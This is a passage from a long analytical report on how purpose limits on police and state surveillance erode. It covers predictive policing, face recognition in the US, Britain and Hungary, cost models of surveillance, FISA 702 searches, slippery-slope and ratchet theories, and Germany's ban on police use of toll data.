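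Some of this work continues under other names. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software. The company said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. It had already bought another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018. Chicago's police told the inspector general that they might build new models to predict who would be involved in violence.

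Person scoring has also continued in Europe, although the EU now bans some crime prediction. In Britain, which the ban does not cover, the campaign group Statewatch published documents in 2025 about a Ministry of Justice project to estimate which people were most likely to kill. The ministry said the project was only research and used data on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch said the data also covered people with no convictions.

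## How did face recognition move from borders and serious crime to street checks?

With the right face recognition app, an officer can learn the name of a stranger walking past who has no police record and isn't carrying a phone. Plate readers, by contrast, track cars, and Chicago's scores ranked people the police had already arrested.

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called a *template*, and measures how similar two templates are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold the operator has set, the software reports a match.

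*One-to-one verification* compares a face with a single photograph, as a passport gate does, to check that people are who they claim to be. *One-to-many search* compares a face with every image in a database to find out who someone is. *Live scanning* compares every face that passes a camera with a *watchlist* of people the police want to find. British police sort their uses of face recognition into retrospective, operator-initiated and live, according to Neighbourhood Watch's *Government launches consultation facial recognition technology*. A retrospective search starts from an existing image, such as a frame from a shop's camera. In an operator-initiated search, an officer photographs someone in the street and looks them up immediately.

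### Why low error rates still produce false matches

Suppose police scan 100,000 people at a festival, and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The software correctly flags 18 of the 20, but it also flags one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 100 innocent people. Despite the low error rate, roughly 85 per cent of the alerts are wrong.

These numbers are invented, but something similar happened in Cardiff. In June 2017, South Wales Police scanned crowds around the Champions League football final and later reported 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false.

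The outcome depends heavily on the error rate. If the software wrongly flagged only one person in 100,000, police at the festival would get one false alert and 18 correct ones. Police can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold for a match, but the software will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

Searching a larger database produces more false matches, because every extra photograph is another possible lookalike. If the false-match rate were one in a million per comparison (also an invented figure), a single search of 250 million images would produce about 250 wrong matches. A system can show only the closest few, but without a strict threshold it will always return someone, even if the person being searched for isn't in the database.

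### From American airports to the street

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) announced face recognition at ports of entry in September 2018, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Travellers at a border say who they are and normally carry a document to prove it. If there is a problem with a match, CBP checks the document, as EPIC (2025) and allied groups noted in a letter to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of CBP and ICE.

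By autumn 2025, officers from both agencies were also using face recognition on the street through an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app returns biographical details and shows whether the person has a deportation order (Cox, 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). The app can also read fingerprints through the phone's camera.

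Illinois and Chicago sued over the face recognition app in January 2026, saying it had been used for more than 100,000 scans in the field. ICE had previously limited face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*.

DHS extended face recognition to street checks through internal decisions. Ban the Cams' *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), a campaign group's summary of official records, reports that the department weakened its privacy reviews and removed department-wide limits on face recognition, which let it approve ICE and CBP's app quickly. This fits Naarttijärvi's idea of a safeguard rollback. DHS told The Washington Post that the app had "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on access, use and retention.

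DHS's own privacy paperwork indicates that people cannot opt out of a scan and that the department keeps the data for 15 years, including data on US citizens and lawful permanent residents (EPIC, 2025). If an officer scans an American by mistake in 2026, the record could remain until 2041.

Published figures for the number of images vary. Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* took its number from 404 Media's reporting on the app's user manuals. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) used federal records describing the government databases behind the app. The figures may cover different collections. Both count images rather than people, and one traveller can have several photographs on file.

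404 Media reported that the app misidentified one woman twice, and that officers had used it on US citizens. One woman's case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but even one wrong identification per 1,000 scans would have meant about 100 errors among the uses that Illinois and Chicago counted.

A wrong match does the most harm when an officer treats it as proof. Ban the Cams points out that the app produces leads, which need checking, although DHS presents it as a way to identify people. EPIC and its allies objected that ICE lets officers treat a match as definitive, while CBP, which developed the app, does not. They also thought scanning people in the street would be just as disturbing if the software never made a mistake.

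### An app for local police

In November 2025 CBP released a face-recognition app for state and local police. Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant-rights legal group, describes a version that reportedly gave officers no detailed information about the person they scanned, only an instruction to release that person or contact ICE. The group could not tell which departments, if any, were using the app, and it had disappeared from Google's store by February 2026.

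In June 2026, Cox reported on an internal DHS document about a new app that would let local officers verify someone's immigration status. ICE planned to offer it to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) identified the app as the ICE Task Force Module and reported that the plan covered more than 1,200 departments in 32 states and that the app could search 250 million DHS images.

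These figures describe a plan, not the number of departments using the app. But two weeks later, Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that a few departments were past the planning stage.

| Step | Who may use it | For what | What check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports of entry, from 2018 | Border officers | Confirming travellers' identities | Officers check documents if a match is in doubt |
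| Mobile Fortify, in use by autumn 2025 | ICE and CBP officers on the street | Identifying people and finding deportation orders | Internal privacy review; no opt-out |
| ICE Task Force Module, disclosed June 2026 | Potentially officers in more than 1,200 local departments | Verifying immigration status | Internal privacy review |

When face recognition moved to street checks, its purpose changed and the safeguards on its use weakened, but it stayed within one federal department. The plan to extend it to local police mainly adds users. Nate Wessler of the ACLU called the DHS document "embarrassingly cursory" and argued that local officers have no training for immigration decisions.

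Federal law already lets ICE deputise local officers for immigration work, and the app's name suggests that it is meant for them. If these officers would question people about their immigration status anyway, a quick and correct match could spare some people a trip to a detention centre. That argument depends on how often the match is correct and on whether officers accept other evidence when it is wrong. It also hardly applies to people whom officers would not have stopped without the app.

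### Live scanning in Britain

British police first used live face recognition at big public events. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and South Wales Police followed at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. By that December, South Wales Police were scanning Christmas shoppers. One of them, the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges, took the force to court.

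Bridges won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The force's watchlists could include wanted people and suspects, but also vulnerable people and anyone of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The judges held that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They did not ban live scanning, and police continued to use it under revised policies.

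Accuracy has improved a great deal since Cardiff. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live scanning in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts among more than three million faces. This addresses much of the worry about false matches, at least for that force's cameras and settings, but not the objection that the police scan about 3,000 faces for each arrest.

The police case has also become stronger. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Those arrested included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault, but the announcement does not break down all 173 arrests by offence. The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year. The arrests are good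 evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the announcement does not compare Croydon with a similar area that had no cameras.

Police now also use face recognition to check on people they are not seeking to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, they used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or rules on notifying the police. The other 79 had apparently done nothing wrong that day. Monitoring people who may be obeying the rules is a different purpose from catching fugitives, even if many people would support these checks because the targets were sex offenders.

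Parliament has never passed a law specifically on face recognition. Big Brother Watch (2026) complains that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies without one, and the Home Office itself calls the existing rules a "vast patchwork system".

### The proposed British law

The government opened a consultation in December 2025. The minister who announced it told Parliament that face recognition could be "a valuable tool in tackling serious crime" but accepted that there were "legitimate concerns", according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025). The government replied on 4 November 2026, almost nine months after the consultation closed.

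Under the proposals, police could use face recognition only when they believe wanted people may be in the area, and its use would have to be proportionate. Independent testers would check the software for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would oversee the police and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Businesses would get their own code of practice.

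This would be a stronger check than the present one, but the purpose limit looks loose. A shoplifter who has missed a court date is also "wanted", and in a busy city centre the police could nearly always expect some wanted person to walk by. Much will depend on how the law defines proportionality. Britain's reform of council surveillance set a minimum sentence that the offence had to carry, but the government's announcement contains nothing so definite.

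The law may also cover more than the police. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes "specific powers and obligations" for law enforcement and other public bodies. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, had argued that the rules should bind every public body that enforces the law, including councils and the tax and benefits departments. Leaving those bodies unregulated is hard to defend. But when RIPA regulated surveillance by councils, which once watched dog owners, it also gave them a legal basis for it. If the new law gives councils powers as well as duties, they could start using live scanning.

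William Webster, the independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but wants far more detail. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Webster had watched recent deployments and seen police forces work in different ways. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament, but it had already invested £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans.

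One open question is which photographs the police may search. The Home Office's *Options assessment* raises the possibility of police access to images on other government databases. If these included passport photographs, the police could search the faces of millions of people who are not suspected of any crime.

### Hungary's petty offences

Hungary already has a database of this kind. A 2015 law governs a national register of face templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences, along with any criminal and asylum records. *Legal analysis*, by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, describes two ways to search it. In the standard procedure, the police send a photograph to the state forensic institute, where two experts must independently agree on a match. In the automatic procedure, which covers petty offences and identity checks, the police connect to the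 system directly. It returns the five closest matches, and officers decide which may be the suspect.

In most automatic searches, the majority of the results must be wrong, unless several of the five come from the same person's documents. An officer choosing among lookalikes also has less expertise than the forensic staff and probably more interest in finding a culprit.

Until 2025, Hungarian police could use face recognition for a petty offence only if the offence could lead to detention. On 17 March that year, MPs from Viktor Orbán's governing majority introduced a bill to change this. Parliament passed it within a day, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025) recounts, and the main provisions took effect on 15 April.

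The new law banned gatherings that break a 2021 rule against showing homosexuality or gender transition to under-18s. This allowed the police to ban Pride marches. Anyone who attended a banned march after a police warning committed a petty offence and risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. The law also allowed face recognition for every petty offence, including jaywalking.

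The government said it was protecting children. The act, the Hungarian Parliament's *a gyülekezési jogról szóló 2018. évi LV. törvénynek a gyermekek védelmével összefüggő* (2025), gives the same reason for banning the marches and fining marchers, and reserves the money from those fines for child protection. Its preamble doesn't mention face recognition. Someone who accepted the case for banning the marches would still need a separate reason to let police run a jaywalker's face through a national database.

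ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that observers saw face-recognition vans at the 2025 Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs. These sightings don't establish that the police identified anyone, but the vans could have frightened people away. Prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor and a Pécs activist over their part in organising the marches.

### The legal challenges in Hungary

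Most of the legal action concerned the ban on Pride. Hungary's supreme court repeatedly upheld police bans, but on 21 April 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that the child-protection rule behind them broke EU law (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok*, 2026).

Opponents of the face-recognition rule made less progress. EDRi argued that it broke the EU AI Act's ban on most live face recognition by police, and more than 40 organisations asked the European Commission to investigate. The Commission had criticised the law in 2025, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. A year after the change, ECNL still described the use of face recognition in Hungary as "unchallenged".

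Péter Magyar's government replaced Orbán's in May 2026. On 4 June, prosecutors announced that they had dropped the charges against the mayor and the activist, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026). The police accepted the June march in Budapest, but the 2025 rules were still in force, as HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported. Six organisations asked Parliament to restore the old limit on face recognition and then consult the public about which offences justify its use.

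On 13 October, Hungary's parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the child-protection law (Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026)). The face-recognition rule is in a separate act, so ending the restrictions on Pride would not by itself stop the police from using face recognition to search for jaywalkers.

### Administrative transfer, drift and open legislation

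Hungary made its change openly, and went furthest in lowering how serious an offence had to be. By Koops's definition this was hardly function creep, because Parliament voted on an explicit expansion. But a day left very little time to object, and the governing majority had the votes anyway. The published text was more useful afterwards, because the six organisations could name the exact provisions they wanted repealed, and a new majority has the power to repeal them.

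Opponents of the American apps have fewer grounds for a challenge, because DHS changed its own rules and Cox had to obtain an internal document to reveal the plan for local police. A later administration could withdraw the apps as easily as this one introduced them, but it would have to decide what to do with 15 years' worth of stored scans. Police departments that rely on the app by then would probably lobby to keep it.

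Britain comes closest to the gradual change that Koops describes. The police remained the main users of face recognition, but they gradually used it in more places, on more occasions and with more equipment. Bridges could challenge this because the police used marked vans in public, and critics could cite the force's figures from Cardiff. But Parliament will debate the new law about ten years after the first trials. Police forces can now point to thousands of arrests, so MPs are much more likely to argue about the conditions for using face recognition than to refuse to allow it.

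## Why do limits erode?

Much of the spread described so far makes sense if officials weigh what a use is worth to them against what it costs them, and technology keeps lowering that cost. When Hungary, Britain and the United States widened their use of face recognition, the software and photographs mostly existed already, so the new uses cost little extra.

### A simple model

Suppose an official goes ahead with a use when

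B > R + A + pP

B is the benefit to the official's agency, R is the running cost (mostly staff time), and A is the effort of getting approval. The last term multiplies the chance that someone detects an improper use (p) by the penalty (P).

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a school district wants to know where a family lives. The answer is worth $300 to the district, and an officer's time costs $50 an hour. The officer has a 1 per cent chance of being caught and suffering a penalty equivalent to $1,000, so the expected penalty is $10. Following the family takes 30 hours, and a plate-reader search takes one minute. If a magistrate must approve the search, the application and the trip to court take eight hours.

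| | Following the family | Database search | Database search with a magistrate's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Running cost | $1,500 | $1 | $1 |
| Effort of approval | $0 | $0 | $400 |
| Expected penalty | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Total cost | $1,510 | $11 | $411 |
| Does it go ahead? | No | Yes | No |

The district cares about school places equally in all three columns. The check is worthwhile when it takes a minute, as it did in Buford, but not when it requires going to court, as British councils have had to do for covert surveillance since 2012.

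Punishment alone would have to be severe to have the same effect. If auditors caught 1 per cent of improper searches, the penalty would need to be about $30,000 to deter the search. If the penalty were $1,000, they would have to catch roughly 30 per cent.

A fixed approval cost also filters out less important cases without anyone having to define a serious crime. If finding a murderer is worth $50,000 to a police force, a $400 application won't deter it. But the cost will also stop some small uses that most people would support, such as finding the owner of an abandoned car.

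The model leaves out a good deal. A magistrate may refuse, which lowers the expected benefit of applying. An officer with a working login may skip the application, so an approval rule still depends on someone noticing when officers ignore it. Poole's council did follow a family, perhaps because it valued the answer more highly or regarded the officer's salary as already spent. Most importantly, the formula omits the family's loss of privacy, so what it predicts an agency will do can be quite different from what the agency ought to do.

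### What it costs to follow someone

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a US Supreme Court case, police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so police would do it only in an unusually important investigation.

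Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) gives some, starting from an FBI agent's pay and benefits of about $50 per working hour.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 |
| One car with a cell-site simulator | $105 | $105 |
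| GPS device attached to the car | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

The saving comes almost entirely from staff time. A radio beeper still requires two agents in a car behind the suspect, whereas agents using a GPS device only have to install and remove it. Over 28 days, following a suspect with five cars costs $184,800, which is 770 times the $240 cost of using a GPS device.

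These rough estimates use the phone companies' 2009 prices and leave out the cost of buying equipment and analysing the results, so a small department's first case would cost far more. But GPS would still be much cheaper even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a new technique as a search under the Constitution if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. They build on the legal scholar Harry Surden's idea that practical obstacles work like unwritten rights, which legislators can replace with written rights when technology removes the obstacles. They admit the tenfold line is "somewhat arbitrary".

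Their rule would not cover cell-site simulators, because an hour of tracking with one costs more than a third as much as an hour of tracking with five cars. Yet Baltimore's police used simulators thousands of times, often in minor cases. The hourly figures apply only when agents already know where the suspect is, and a detective looking for a stolen phone has nobody to follow. A better measure would be the cost of getting the location police want, rather than the cost of an hour's tracking. The two measures differ even more for plate readers, which can show where a car was last month, because no number of agents could go back and follow it.

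Soltani (2014), in *The Cost of Surveillance*, warned that once tracking costs next to nothing, old laws will be the only limit on it. Jacques (2014), in *Better police surveillance technologies come at a cost*, cites the law professor Stephen Rushin's view that American courts generally do not regulate tools that merely make lawful police work more efficient. Rushin also estimated that the share of police departments using some surveillance technology rose from about 20 per cent in 1997 to more than 70 per cent in 2007.

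### What happened when the FBI made searches harder

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act provides some large-scale evidence on the approval term. It lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect what Americans write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's name or email address.

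The FBI made 2,964,643 searches of Americans' data under FISA Section 702 in 2021, 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023, according to The Record. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) gives figures of 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025.

During the steepest part of the fall, the FBI changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching this data, which had been included by default. It also required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. A 2024 law then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American. These are small obstacles compared with going to court, and the approvals came from inside the FBI.

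The fall overstates their effect. A few huge batches of searches about a hacking threat had inflated the 2021 total, and the 2024 law also narrowed the permitted purposes. The FBI can no longer search the data solely for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for emergencies and for material that prosecutors must disclose, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. The figures don show how much of the fall came from that ban and how much from extra paperwork. But agents apparently gave up many searches once each one took some effort, which suggests that they had not thought those searches very valuable.

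Only about 28 per cent of the remaining searches returned any information in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. An investigator can accept that success rate when a search takes moments, but probably not when it takes a team of agents.

The 2025 rise also shows that such a fall can partly reverse without a change in the law. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report* reports that officials described the rise as slight. The increase was about a third, though from a very low base.

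### How one decision makes the next one cheaper

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2002), the law professor Eugene Volokh describes how a limited approval can lead to a broader one that most voters would originally have rejected. He uses "slippery slope" for any case in which one decision makes it materially more likely, by whatever route, that other people will later make another.

His main example is a plan to put video cameras on street lamps. The city would record over the tapes every day and would not connect the cameras to face recognition. Suppose that 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or stored tapes, and 60 per cent want cameras with both, but 30 per cent of the people who like cameras in principle think they cost too much.

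The limited plan wins with 56 per cent of the vote, which is 70 per cent of the 80 per cent who like cameras. If the city had proposed face recognition and permanent storage at the start, the plan would have failed with 42 per cent, which is 70 per cent of the 60 per cent who like those features. A few years later, the cameras are up and the money is spent. Someone proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost, and now all 60 per cent support it.

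The people who wanted cameras without face recognition have ended up with a system they oppose, even though no voter has changed their mind about privacy. They would have done better to vote against cameras in the first place. They might have been safe if the city had deliberately bought cameras that could not work with recognition software, or if a constitutional right had prevented the city from adding it.

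Police can now add AI to cameras already in place, though real recognition software isn't free and Volokh's percentages are invented. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* discusses software that analyses video for police in "real-time crime centers", and argues that using it there is a search under the Constitution.

Some of Volokh's other mechanisms work by changing people's views. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he imagines a city that installs cameras to photograph drivers who run red lights. Some residents conclude only that the government may photograph people who are breaking traffic laws. Others conclude that it may record anything people do in public, which makes them more willing to accept cameras across the whole city.

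Enforcement can also create demand for more powers. Volokh (2022), in *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, uses a marijuana ban as an example. Some people would rather keep the drug legal, but once a ban exists they may prefer strict enforcement to a law that everyone ignores. Hungary's parliament took both steps at once when it banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition on people accused of petty offences.

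Volokh's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* points out that limits are especially weak when they are awkward to apply. Naarttijärvi's Verfassungsblog essay gives a Swedish example. In 2008 Sweden let its military signals agency collect communications from cables crossing the border. After a public outcry, the government barred the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. In 2013 it let them direct it, but barred them from receiving intelligence about matters under criminal investigation.

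The government later decided that this second limit was impractical, because if the signals agency picked up signs of a terrorist plot, it would have to stop reporting to the police as soon as the police had enough evidence to open an investigation. In 2019 Sweden removed the limit and instead told the police not to use the intelligence in criminal investigations. The government's reason was sensible, but the police now hold information they are not allowed to use in those investigations.

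Volokh would have liked to support his theory with case studies, but found it very hard to tell whether a first decision caused the second or the second would have happened anyway. A first step can also make the next one less likely, by alarming opponents or by failing so badly that nobody wants more. His camera argument would look weak if cities with many cameras were no more likely to approve face recognition than similar cities with few.

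### Pressures on agencies

Cheapness explains why an agency can widen a use, but not why it would want to.

When a statute is worded broadly, an agency can expand its surveillance without asking for a new law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let investigators demand business records. In 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had used it to collect records of all calls by customers of Verizon, a large phone company. In *The NSA Surveillance Controversy*, Givens (2013) reports that Jim Sensenbrenner, a congressman who had helped write the act, called the collection "an abuse of that law" and said that the act required each request to be linked to an authorised investigation. Givens acknowledges that Sensenbrenner may have had political motives, but the court that oversees such surveillance had clearly accepted a much wider reading than his.

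If wording matters, narrowly written powers should spread less than broad ones. Yet Sweden's phone-tapping law of the 1970s was very narrow, and legislators still built much broader laws on it. Precise wording may only force legislators to expand powers openly. Even that would have been an improvement in Australia, given how councils used section 280.

Money already spent on a tool may also erode limits on its use. A quiet town has few murders to solve with the plate readers it bought, so its police chief may look for other uses to justify the purchase to the council at renewal time. This motive differs from the one Volokh describes. It is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since a search log cannot show whether an officer wanted to justify the cameras or just found them convenient. Comparing departments that paid for a tool with departments that received it free would help test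 the explanation. If both ran minor searches equally often, the spending would not be the cause. Chicago's police gave up their list of risky people despite the money spent on it, which counts slightly against the explanation, although most of that money was not the city's own.

Rivalry between agencies is even harder to demonstrate. The Swedish police gained a role in signals intelligence five years after the government had shut them out, and Australian councils kept asking for phone records after losing their place on the official list. These agencies may have wanted what other agencies had, but having a use for the data would explain both cases equally well. Rivalry would be a more convincing explanation if agencies lobbied for access and then hardly used it, and a poor one if most of them turned down powers they didn't need.

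Suppliers have clearer incentives to spread these tools. A company that charges by subscription earns more as it adds customers, and a shared network of plate readers becomes more useful to each police department as others join. Lipton and Hamid describe how "free" equipment also creates a route for local data to reach federal agencies, including ICE. A counterexample would be a supplier that, before any scandal, gave up sales to limit its product to serious uses. PredPol doesn't qualify, because it advised against forecasting drug crime but kept serving police departments that ignored the advice. Surveillance can also spread without companies promoting it. British councils started following people without being sold the idea, and a public agency in San Diego developed face recognition for the local police.

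Emergencies can make surveillance powers politically easier to approve and harder to repeal. The FBI issued about 8,000 national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval, in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004. Some of that increase was bound to follow the September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people. Givens suggests that such powers outlast the emergency because no politician wants to have repealed an anti-terrorism law a week before an attack, even if the repeal had nothing to do with it. He also offers a less cynical reason, which is that some of these laws may work.

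Contrary to this theory's predictions, a shocking attack does not always bring wider powers, and wider powers do not always stay. After the murder of the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, in 1986, two official inquiries considered wider preventive surveillance and rejected it. In the United States, Congress banned the bulk collection of phone records under section 215 in 2015 and let the section itself lapse in 2020.

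### Do emergency powers only grow?

The idea that each crisis leaves the government with more power is called the *ratchet*, after the tool that turns only one way. Legal scholars Posner and Vermeule argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that the idea's supporters have never identified a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than emergencies do. They add that people who see a ratchet tend to ignore trends in the opposite direction, such as the growth of individual rights.

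The economist Robert Higgs, the ratchet's best-known proponent, complained in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008) that fellow economists dismissed emergencies as outliers in a long-run trend. Weitzman (2021) describes something closer to the missing mechanism. A president can declare a national emergency alone, but since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can end one only through a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. This asymmetry applies to emergency declarations. An ordinary surveillance statute is about as hard to pass as to repeal, except in a crisis, when passing one becomes much easier.

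Posner and Vermeule are right that powers can shrink, as the lapse of section 215 shows. But their alternative explanation, that technology drives the growth, should not reassure anyone who relies on purpose limits. If that is correct, the pressure continues even without an emergency, and tracking a car is unlikely ever to cost $275 an hour again.

Posner and Vermeule also doubt that a ratchet would necessarily be bad. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), they accept that emergencies widen what is politically possible, but note that the American Civil War led to the end of slavery and the Great Depression to social security. These examples show that a crisis can produce good laws, but they are weak evidence about search powers because they are mostly laws that gave people rights or benefits.

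Vermeule (2008) accepts that governments usually gain authority in an emergency and asks the more useful question of whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. Nobody can observe how much that would be, so counting new powers won't settle the question.

Even a clear expansion of purpose can come with stronger safeguards. Until 2025, the approved topics for collection under section 702 were foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The government asked to add drug trafficking. The court that oversees the programme refused in February 2025 because the rules protecting Americans' information at the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were not explicit enough. It approved the change in April, after the government amended the rules, and only those two agencies may collect material on the new topic.

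### Perhaps people want it

Limits may erode simply because wider use is popular. Bolts' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once Surveillance* (2026), which is critical of the technology, notes that many local officials have embraced plate readers and face recognition for public safety. Two callers prompted Poole's investigation, and San Francisco's voters loosened their city's rules. In the model, public demand raises the benefit. An official who responds to that demand is doing what elected governments are supposed to do.

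But people who support a tool don't necessarily support every use of it, such as checking school residency with plate readers that were approved after a shooting. A fairer test is whether a use continues once people know about it. Poole's council stopped using surveillance in school admissions after the publicity, while Buford's school district defended its searches. The wave of cancelled Flock contracts in 2026 suggests that some people had supported the cameras only because they didn't know how police were using them.

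### What a fair sample would need

Nearly all the cases described so far came to light because something had gone wrong. Journalists have little reason to report that a town still uses a camera only to find stolen cars, five years after buying it for that purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cities approve 1,000 tools and 50 of them spread to minor uses. If reporters uncover 40 of the 50 and write about nothing else, readers will see 40 failures out of 40, although only 5 per cent of the approved tools spread.

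The same problem affects arguments about safeguards. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that audit logs only record violations after the fact, and cites officers prosecuted for stalking people with police databases. These cases show that logs sometimes fail to deter misuse, but not how often, because they leave out officers who thought about looking up an ex-partner but remembered the log and didn't.

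Oliver and Kugler (2022) avoided part of this bias by surveying American police departments about surveillance without selecting them for known abuses. But departments could decline to answer, and a single survey can't follow a tool over time. In a collection edited by Straub (2023), Ralf Poscher and Michael Kilchling call for regular, evidence-based monitoring of state surveillance.

A fair sample would include every tool that a group of governments approved in a set period, for example all those approved in one American state between 2027 and 2029. Researchers would record who could use each tool, for what purpose, and with what checks, both at the start and every year for five years. They would do this even for tools that nobody complained about. They would have to decide in advance what counted as a change, because almost any new use can look like a natural extension afterwards.

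Researchers would need to separately analyse tools that a city abandons early, because a camera system that lasted six months without spreading has not shown that its limits work. They would also need to check a random sample of uses against the case files, or departments that keep no records would appear to behave best. The study should also include requests that a council refused, since refusal may be the most effective limit.

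A study of purpose limits would probably find many tools that stayed within their original purpose, some because the rules worked and others because nobody had much reason to use them for anything else. To tell these apart, researchers would need to look for limits that lasted even though officials were tempted to break them and could easily have done so.

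## Which legal purpose limits have held?

For about two decades, German law has barred the police from accessing the data that the motorway toll system collects on lorries. Detectives have wanted this data in murder cases, and the toll operator could easily have supplied it.

### Lorry tolls in Germany

The toll system records a lorry's number plate, its route, and where and when the driver paid, and inspectors can photograph the vehicle. The 2002 law that set up the toll let officials use the data only to collect the toll and check payment.

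That wording failed almost immediately. In August 2003, after someone stole a container lorry fitted with a toll device, a local court in Gummersbach interpreted the limit narrowly and ordered the toll data seized. The federal data protection commissioner asked for clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence forbidding anyone to transmit, use or seize the data under any other law.

The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) explains why that sentence mattered in *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005). Germany's general data protection law let public bodies reuse data to prosecute crimes, and the code of criminal procedure gave investigators broad powers to obtain evidence. The new sentence meant that neither law could be used to get toll data for prosecutions. Australia's 2015 law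 on phone records had no such sentence, so councils could keep using section 280.

Pressure to lift the ban came in late 2005, when prosecutors could not use toll data against a driver who had killed someone with a lorry. The research service thought the ban might raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only way to solve a murder, but found no sign that this was such a case. It also suggested that parliament consider replacing the ban with the ordinary exceptions.

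An interior minister went further and announced a bill to lift the limit, according to Humanistische Union's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*. The civil liberties group replied that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that the limit applied. Its *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden* argued against opening the data even for a murder inquiry. Investigators knew only that the killer might be a lorry driver, so they would have had to search the records of hundreds or thousands of innocent people.

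The ban also held during a long hunt for a lorry driver who had fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles. Federal police caught him in 2013 after setting up their own plate readers along motorways. The ban did not spare other drivers from surveillance, but it meant the police had to build a separate system for one serious case and could not search years of existing records.

Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, has since loosened the rules for other uses. One bill dealt with the use of toll data for statistics and as evidence in proceedings over unpaid tolls and minor offences. According to a later bill, from 2023, other uses had so far required anonymised data. It proposed also allowing *pseudonymised* data, in which codes replace identifying details but someone with the key can reverse them. Neither change gave detectives access to the toll records.

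The clear wording probably helped the ban last, since an official can't quietly reinterpret a sentence that explicitly forbids seizure. The ban may also have lasted because the police had other ways to investigate and hauliers had a commercial interest in keeping their routes private. One surviving statute is not enough to show which of these mattered most.

### American tax records

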